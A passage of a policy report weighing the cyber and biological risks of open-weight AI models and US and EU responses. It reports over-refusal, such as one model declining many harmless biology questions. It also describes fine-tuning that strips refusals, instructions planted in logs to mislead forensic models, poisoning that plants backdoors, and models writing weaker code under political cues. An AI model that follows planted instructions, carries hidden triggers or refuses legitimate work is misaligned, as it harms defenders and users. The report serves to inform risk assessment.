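Privacy is still a problem with both schemes. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it keep their data, although customers with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can opt out for internal work. OpenAI may restrict some abilities when it cannot see the customer's requests, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

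Vetted access now removes much of the obstacle that Hugging Face met, if a company plans ahead and accepts these conditions. An open model is more useful to a company that must keep its data in-house or hasn't applied for access when an attack begins. It isn't clear how well the vetting schemes keep attackers out. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of the schemes' effect on misuse.

### Who gains more

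A software maker has its own source code, knows how the parts fit together and can fix the flaws it finds. The public record suggests that these advantages help it find flaws with AI. From January to October 2026, organisations published 89,749 entries in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Lbath and colleagues found that entries from companies and projects about their own software rose 2.8-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for entries from outside researchers and similar groups. They conclude that code owners have gained the most from AI-assisted searching so far. But under 3% of the 2026 entries credit an AI system, so the cause of the increase is uncertain.

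An attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw. Suppose a company's systems contain 20 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each. If the company fixes 16, the attacker still has a 76% chance of finding at least one of the remaining four (1 − 0.7⁴). If it fixes 19, the chance falls to 30%. This assumes the two sides find flaws independently. If both use the same open model, the attacker will tend to find flaws the company has already fixed, which is an advantage of giving defenders the attacker's tool.

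That advantage depends on repairs, which are slow. Most of the times below are medians that Lbath and colleagues measured. The figures on installation come from an earlier study they cite. The last row covers only flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Report to fix, Zero Day Initiative (a programme that passes flaws to vendors), 2016–2026 | 96–119 days, depending on the year |
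| Report to fix, Chrome, 2026 | 36–45 days |
| Report to fix, Chrome flaws credited to AI | 16–26 days |
| Time for half of vulnerable machines to get a fix | 27 days with silent updates; 41 with manual ones |
| Public record to listing as exploited, 2022–2026 | 2–5 days, depending on the year |

Defenders with Mythos Preview had 143 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If they reported a flaw on the first day, a typical vendor outside Chrome would need roughly 100 to 120 days to fix it. Half of the machines might have the fix a month or so later, at about the time the open model came out. This is a rough estimate, since medians from different programmes don't strictly add up, but it shows why a lag of several months can be too short even when defenders act at once. Many organisations are slower still. Verizon reports that in 2025 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers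 were known to be using.

More searching can also overwhelm the people who do the repairs, and attackers can still use a flaw that defenders have found until it is fixed. By November 2026 Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to the maintainers of other people's software, who had fixed 165 of the flaws, or 5%. Of another 1,871 reports that a security firm had reviewed first, maintainers had fixed 25%. For Google's Big Sleep, which sends far fewer reports, they had fixed 94%. The programmes cover different software, so the way they report flaws may not explain the whole difference.

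Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out. Organisations that install updates slowly are exposed to such attacks even if the software's maker did everything right.

So far the public record does not show attackers moving faster. The time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited has shown no clear trend since 2022, and public exploit code took slightly longer to appear in 2026 than in earlier years. Using a different measure, the security company Mandiant estimated that by 2025 the average attack already came a week before the fix. To explain the lack of change in their own data, Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept pace with more flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using these models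 at scale or in ways the records capture.

A recent case suggests that attackers are making progress. In late September and early October, intruders breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This account is second-hand, and the attacker may have used DeepSeek's own service rather than the open weights, as the Zhuhai hacker did. The case does show that weak defences are a problem for large organisations too.

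Small organisations have the least to gain directly from open models, since few have the hardware or staff to run a near-frontier one. They benefit mainly when their suppliers use open models to fix products and the updates install automatically. In a July 2026 working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) judged that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time.

Releasing one more open model mainly gives large software makers privacy and a lower price, because these companies, which make most of the important repairs, can already search their code with closed models that are months ahead. But it gives a new ability to attackers who could not get past the closed models' filters. A release therefore probably helps attackers more than defenders in finding and exploiting flaws, at least until most machines have the fixes. Investigating a breach is different, because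 the filters often block defenders from doing that work with closed models.

### The risks of relying on a foreign model

A model can also put its own user at risk. The House committees conclude in the fifth finding of their report that the risks are rising as Chinese models become more capable, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises the evidence, reports that somebody reduced the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This endangers other people more than the user, and a defender could spend the same money to stop the model refusing legitimate work.

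#### Unsafe code

The committees' other evidence includes research showing that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request touches on politics. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, the organisation the code was for. With no such detail, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% was. Another model graded the code, and a person who checked a sample found its grades right about 91% of the time.

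CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given the model negative associations with certain names, which then affected unrelated work. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, raised the possibility of intent in the headline of its article *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), but the experiment does not establish intent.

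Newer models vary widely in how secure their code is. Booz Allen, an American government contractor, tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 for *What's in America's Code?*. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, with increases of 130%, 20% and 5%. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, showed no change and had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Because of refusals, only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs could be scored, and these were spread over many conditions. Booz Allen found no backdoors. A defender who uses any of these models to write patches should test the code under the same instructions the model will have in real use.

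#### Planted instructions

Hijacking is a particular concern in forensic work, because the attacker wrote much of the text that the model has to read. An intruder could leave an instruction in a log for the model to ignore certain commands. Lbath and colleagues cite an experiment in which text planted in a log misled a model.

The risk depends heavily on the model. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's 2026 hijacking tests, but none of those tests hid instructions in logs, and only one task included automated attacks. The results therefore don't show that GLM-5.2 would be safe when reading a log written by a skilled attacker.

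#### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. War on the Rocks cites work by Anthropic and AISI in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in a model with 13 billion parameters. Testers are unlikely to find a backdoor unless they happen to try its trigger, and nobody can simply read billions of weights to find it.

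There is no public evidence for the suspicion that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor in a major model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), a summary of reporting by Rest of World. This is only modest reassurance, because backdoors are hard to detect. Running the model on a machine without internet access would keep it from sending secrets out, but it could still overlook traces left by a particular group of attackers or write a weak patch. A second model from another developer could check its work.

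Replacing a model after someone discovers a fault can also take time. DoorDash told the House committees that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately, but that moving one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Defenders could choose an American open model from the start, but they would give up some capability. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

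## Biological weapons

The case for publishing weights may be weaker for biology than for hacking, because an engineered pandemic could kill millions and a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software fix.

Defenders also gain less from the attacker's knowledge. Open models help with ordinary medical research, but little of that research requires the most dangerous information. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models handle risky biology questions, argues that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge needs restricting.

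A biological attack can fail in more ways than a cyberattack. A hacker can carry out a whole attack from a computer, but someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and has to avoid suspicion throughout. A model can give advice, but people disagree about whether advice is what would-be attackers lack.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. The first was whether attackers could retrain the larger version to reach the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI considers a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could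 get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

OpenAI considered an attacker who has AI expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but can't build such a model from scratch. Its researchers did what this attacker might do, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the model comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model's general abilities did not suffer.

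The researchers also tried to make the model as capable as possible in each field. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, and taught it to search the web while it reasoned. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag puzzles. They gave the model hacking tools and a web browser, but blocked the sites that gave away the solutions.

They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025 that the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model. They also compared gpt-oss there with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

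Retraining made gpt-oss more useful for harmful biology. On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The improvement came partly from removing refusals and partly from greater ability. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

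The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two models did about equally well on average. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, but often only by a little. OpenAI had not retrained the other open models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. Even so, another open model matched or nearly matched it on most tests.

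The hacking results were weaker. Retraining produced a small improvement on professional-level puzzles, which could have been chance, and no version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3. OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, four of them easy, and no model completed any of them without hints. The researchers tried several other ways to improve the hacking scores, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

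OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The company decided that the release would add little risk and published the weights. It acknowledged that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities that were already public. It also warned that small marginal risks could add up over successive releases.

The study is the most thorough that any developer has published on an open model, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and most of the tests used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous work. The researchers noted that they might have missed some of the model's potential, for example because they did not restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

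### What the study can no longer show

The models in the study are now out of date, so it cannot show that today's open models fall below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. OpenAI was already treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss. It did the same with GPT-5.5 in 2026, as Marshall and colleagues report. The open model GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out between those two closed models. If GLM-5.2 is as capable in biology as it is in other areas, it might well count as High by OpenAI's standard.

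There is little public evidence on whether open-weight models match the leading closed models in their ability to help people develop biological weapons. CAISI measured general scientific ability, which is related but much broader. On olympiad-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74.5% and 73.5%, against 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. On graduate-level questions in the same sciences, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 strong biological safeguards because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. An open model with similar scores in general science is now available without those safeguards. However, the tests did not cover laboratory work or weapons, and developers set different thresholds for concern.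 Google DeepMind judged that its Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the company's critical level for such weapons.

The hacking results have become outdated even faster. Kimi K3.1 Pro has taken over simulated networks that are probably much harder than the ones gpt-oss failed to take over. Extra training also improved GLM-5.2's hacking far more than gpt-oss's. OpenAI attributed most of gpt-oss's failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Newer open models are better at long tasks, so an attacker might gain much more by retraining one.

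OpenAI's method remains useful, but other developers would have to apply it to newer models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes biological and chemical weapons in its safety evaluation of Beam, an American open model that the company considers competitive with GLM-5.2. No developer of a leading Chinese model seems to have published a study in which it retrained its own model to be as dangerous as possible in biology.

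### Which questions open models answer

There is more evidence on whether open models will answer dangerous questions than on how good their answers are. CAISI put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2 and to American models with their public filters switched on. GLM-5.2 answered far more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

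Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio tested 52 models with 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse when they come from the general public. They gave each model every request ten times and counted a block by the developer's filter as a refusal.

| Model | High-risk biology requests refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 73.5% |
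| Grok 4.20 (closed) | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | 5.6% |

The best open model refused only slightly less often than GPT-5.5, so closed models are not necessarily stricter. The figures for Opus 4.8, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.5 come from a second round of tests in July 2026. A few weeks earlier, Gemini had refused only 45.5% of the requests. Its refusal rate rose after Google began blocking such requests before they reached the model, which Google could not have done for downloaded copies. But GPT-5.5 and Grok refused less often in the second round than in the first.

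Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of 144 harmless biology questions, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of the questions Sonnet 4.6 refused were about subjects close to the dangerous ones.

DeepSeek V3.1, an open model from 2025, answered 379 of the 398 high-risk requests on its own. Using six models instead of one raised the total only to 388. A new open model can therefore add little marginal risk by answering requests that existing models refuse. It adds risk mainly if its answers are better, and this test did not measure answer quality.

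### Trials with novices

Controlled trials come closer to measuring uplift because they compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. The results depend heavily on the task.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect, on tasks done at a computer. The study recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants worked on problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting all the help available. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting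 sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

AI has made less difference to planning an attack, which draws on more kinds of knowledge. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked people with limited scientific training to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used a model. The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues also cite an earlier RAND Corporation exercise in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. Models from summer 2023 made no statistically significant difference to how workable those plans were.

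The main laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters, as an open model does on a private server.

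| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore slightly reduce the chance of success, barely change it or substantially increase it, but a fourfold improvement like the one on computer tasks is unlikely.

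So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Participants also varied in how well they used the models. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have helped interpret one.

The trial used closed models, mostly from the first half of 2025, and anyone can now download a more generally capable model. The trial is therefore better evidence of how much older open models could help novices than of how much GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro could.

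Testing may also be too slow to guide decisions about open weights. In a post published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, one of the organisers of the Active Site trial proposes running such trials about twice a year. If a trial shows that a closed model is riskier than expected, its developer can then tighten the safeguards, but the organiser accepts that this does not work for irreversible releases. Almost eight months passed between the Active Site trial's first session and the publication of its results, about as long as the longest recent estimates of the lag between closed and open models. An equally capable open model could therefore be public before a trial of the closed one had produced results.

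### What experts expected in 2025

No trial can measure the chance of a real epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under different assumptions about AI and safeguards.

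| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several expert teams on a virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with closed models, protection against jailbreaks and DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

In DNA-order screening, companies that make genetic material to order verify who the customer is and check whether the order looks suspicious. The survey assumed that major economies would make screening compulsory. Screening applies whichever model the customer used, so publishing a model's weights does not remove it. However, a model might help a customer evade the checks, and Marshall and colleagues say models should always refuse requests for such help.

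In the flu scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, about nine tenths of that increase. The 0.4% estimate is for closed models and DNA screening together, so it does not show how much of the benefit the experts expected from keeping weights private. The scenario also restricts only frontier models, so much of the protection from private weights could disappear if an open model reached the same ability some months later.

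These percentages are judgements, and a few years without such an epidemic could not show which estimate was closer, because one would happen about once in 330 years at 0.3% a year and once in 67 at 1.5%. The experts have a mixed record on related questions. Most of them thought AI would not match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. The retrained gpt-oss then performed about as well as o3 on a group of SecureBio tests that included a text-only version of that test, so the condition for the 1.5% estimate may have applied to an open model since August 2025.

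Experts and superforecasters, however, overestimated how much AI would help participants in the Active Site trial. They expected 27% of the participants with AI to finish the core tasks, against 12% of the others, but only 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of the others did. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results. The survey's estimates might also be lower if the institute repeated it with the same assumptions, but the models have improved since then.

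### The argument from tacit skill

Sceptics reply that success on tests has little to do with making a weapon, because laboratory work depends on tacit skills, such as keeping a sample clean or recognising unhealthy cells. People learn these skills through practice or by watching others. Sceptics therefore argue that a better model gives attackers more written information but not the practical skills they lack.

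The Active Site trial supports much of this argument. Novices with the best models of the time rarely finished and did no better overall than those without them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Other results from the trial fit the argument less well. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, a task expected to be difficult because it requires tacit skill, and AI seemed to help most on this task. On another core task, the models often gave wrong information about which materials to use, a gap in knowledge that better models could fill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, reports that leading models now match or exceed experts at multi-step work on a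 computer. OpenAI's o4-mini also wrote and ran the instructions for a laboratory robot that joined pieces of DNA. Robots could replace some of the manual skill, though an attacker would need access to one. UK AISI found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments, but good advice alone does not give a novice the skill to carry it out.

A model's help with other stages of an attack can matter even if laboratory work, which requires tacit skill, is the hardest stage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 40% chance of making a workable plan, a 25% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 50% chance of carrying out the release. The overall chance of success is the product of these, 0.25%. A model that doubles the chance of a workable plan doubles the total to 0.5%, even though the laboratory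 work is as hard as before. If the model also makes success in the laboratory 1.4 times as likely, the total is 0.7%. However, an attacker who has no chance of succeeding in the laboratory gains nothing from a better plan.

The argument is also weaker for people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. People with such training are far fewer than people with none, but they are closer to being able to make a weapon. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of what they could do with a current open model with its refusals removed.

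## Whether limits on release would reduce the risk

Even when a release is dangerous, a government may have no way to prevent it. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so American and European law reaches them mainly through their customers, and nobody can recall weights already published. During the summer of 2026, American officials considered several kinds of limit, often without separating the aim of protecting American companies from the aim of keeping a model away from attackers. Companies face the risk that a model might behave badly or that its supplier might change the terms. A rule against using Kimi K3 can reduce that risk, but it does almost nothing to stop attackers, because people already willing to break the law will ignore the ban.

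### The debate in Washington

In 2025, before K3's release, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

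Moonshot's launch of K3 on July 16, 2026, revived these plans. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists the measures officials floated that month, including emergency powers over commercial transactions, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. Much of the officials' public complaint was about distillation. They accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. That complaint concerns property and competition and does not depend on whether K3 can hack.

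On August 4 the White House showed technology companies a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models before release. It followed a June 2 executive order that asked developers to give the government access to models 30 days before release. The framework is voluntary and does not cover open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese state news report, adds that the government might review open models later if their abilities increase sharply.

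Exempting open models is backwards as a safety measure, because the developer of a closed model can still repair or withdraw it after release. The exemption probably had more to do with competition. BSS's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) suggests that it was meant to help the United States keep up with China, and reports that Trump had warned against restrictions that would put the country in second place. In August officials could also argue that open models were well behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 has weakened that argument. Even if the scheme had covered open models, it would not have bound Kimi's developer, Moonshot, because it was American and voluntary.

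Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reports that by the end of August a draft order to create a public-private body to supervise releases had stalled, and the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a milder approach in Congress, where legislation would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

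### Bans on use

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the fullest case for protecting American users in a report published on November 20. Since April they had collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, perform near the frontier and are easy to customise. The committees concluded that no American open model competes at the same price and performance.

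Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported that Anysphere built its Composer 2 product on Moonshot's Kimi, while Airbnb said its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models and accessed the few Chinese ones through approved American providers. We cannot tell from three well-known technology companies how common such use is elsewhere.

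The committees made 12 recommendations, including that the government support an American open-weight programme, test Chinese models systematically, and set a standard for where models come from. Companies would keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* reports that Senator Tom Cotton had asked for a similar ban on use by agencies and contractors, arguing that audits offer only limited assurance against backdoors.

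Such a ban could protect the users it covers from hidden faults and from dependence on a foreign supplier. The committees compare the models with telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect models to be harder to trace, because people can rename them and build them into other products. A bill of materials would therefore be useful even without a ban.

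These measures could take a model away from defenders while leaving attackers with access to it. Under a strict ban, a power company's security team could do what Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 only by using a weaker American open model or a closed one to which it had already arranged vetted access. An exception for investigating breaches would solve much of this problem. As a precedent, a 2025 bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies included exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to Cheddar's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*.

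A ban might also slow future releases by reducing Chinese developers' income. But the committees themselves report that the leading developers are losing a lot of money and have support from state funds and subsidised computing, so losing some American customers might not change their plans.

### Export controls

An export control on weights works only while someone still controls the weights. When the Commerce Department restricted access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could disable both models worldwide, as Khawam recounts. Moonshot could switch off its own service too, but downloaded copies of K3 would keep working.

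American export rules also generally do not cover information that anyone can freely obtain. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on model weights, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, applied only to closed models. The US government could try to stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model, but this would currently do little to prevent hacking, because the best open models are Chinese and already public. It would help more if an American company planned to publish a model much more capable than these.

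As Khawam argues, controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one before a model is published is the supply of advanced chips. In the statement Anthropic published, Dario Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that restricting them would also make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot obtained advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access, the practice by which Chinese companies use chips abroad over the internet instead of importing them.

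The other proposal is to stop distillation. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes this as the core of the companies' development strategy. If that is right, stopping it would lengthen the lag between closed and open models. Extending a five-month lag to ten months would give many software makers time to fix a flaw, and many customers time to install the fix, before an open model could find the flaw.

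It is uncertain how much either measure would delay Chinese open models. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and in 2026 these models were still only about four to eight months behind. They might have been closer without the restrictions, or further behind if nobody had smuggled chips. The evidence on distillation is also disputed in K3's case. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 came out too late for distillation from it to have improved K3 much. Neither measure affects models that are already public. Chip controls also cost American companies sales and encourage Chinese developers to switch to Huawei's chips.

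### Duties on hosts

After a model's weights are released, most people still download or use them through a company. Some companies distribute the files, some run the model for customers, and some rent out servers on which customers run it themselves. A government could impose duties on each kind of company, but these would affect attackers differently.

Removing a model's files from a site such as Hugging Face would inconvenience casual users, but a determined attacker needs only one other copy. Sites outside American jurisdiction can keep offering the files.

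Services that run the model are a better target for regulation because their operators can see the requests. The recorded cases suggest that monitoring might catch real attackers. The malware that hackers sent to Ukrainian officials reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, and the hacker in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's own service. American law could require Hugging Face to monitor requests, but not DeepSeek. Careful attackers would move to a foreign service or a private server, which would take time and money and might lead them to make mistakes.

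Companies that rent out servers usually cannot see what a customer's model is doing, but they could verify the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to run a near-frontier model. This would give police a lead after an attack, though stolen identities and foreign rental companies would weaken the check.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that cloud companies adopt government testing standards, voluntarily at first, with federal purchasing rules to follow. It reports that Microsoft now says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The Commerce Department could go further under its powers over foreign technology in American supply chains. It used these powers in June 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to ban a category of Chinese technology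 in connected vehicles. A similar rule could bar American firms from hosting a named developer's models, or from hosting any Chinese model for certain uses.

The developer's licence is another way to influence hosts. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could make monitoring a condition of that agreement, though there is no public sign that it does.

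Monitoring burdens honest users. If hosts have to block hacking requests, a defender who uses an open model through a service may run into the same refusals as with Claude. Users would also have less privacy. Defenders and attackers who run the model on their own servers would avoid both problems.

### Testing and delay

Of these measures, only testing before publication could keep a dangerous model from attackers entirely, but it requires the developer's cooperation or a government with power over the developer. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that any capable model, wherever it comes from, should have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. Chinese developers want American customers, so this gives them a reason to submit to testing. But if a model fails and its developer publishes it anyway, attackers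 can still get it, and the rule only denies it to American companies.

When a developer sells a model as a service before publishing its weights, there can be enough time to test it in between. UK AISI and CAISI needed only a week to produce their first results for K3, which suggests a review of a few weeks is feasible. But Moonshot published the weights four days later, which was too soon to negotiate a change of plan with the company.

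A threshold also has to concern an ability that is not already public. Withholding a model that hacks about as well as K3.1 Pro would now prevent little. Taking over the network in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, would be a more useful threshold, because GPT-6 Astra can do it and K3.1 Pro failed in all 12 attempts. Testers would need more than 12 attempts to enforce it, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail all 12 about 28% of the time (0.9¹²) and pass as safe. It takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. A biology threshold would be harder to set, since laboratory trials take months.

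Delaying publication is easier for a developer to accept than withholding a model. How much a delay helps depends on whether defenders have fixes ready. Lbath and colleagues reported that half of vulnerable machines get a manually installed fix within 41 days. If installation continues at that rate and the fix is ready on the first day, 79% of the machines are still vulnerable after a two-week delay like Z.ai's, and 22% after 90 days. But Chrome's developers typically take more than two weeks just to write a fix for a flaw credited to AI. A three-month delay would therefore protect far more people, but the developer would lose much of its lead over rivals, and defenders would lose the remaining time if a competitor published a similar model during the delay.

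#### What current law requires

No law in the EU or in the American states with frontier-model rules bans open release as such. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including Chinese companies. It exempts developers who publish weights under a free and open licence from some documentation, though they must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules. It can also order a model off the EU market, which would bind companies that host it there but not people who already have a copy.

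The American state laws below apply to both open and closed models. The details for New York and California come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State law | In force | Main duties of large frontier developers |
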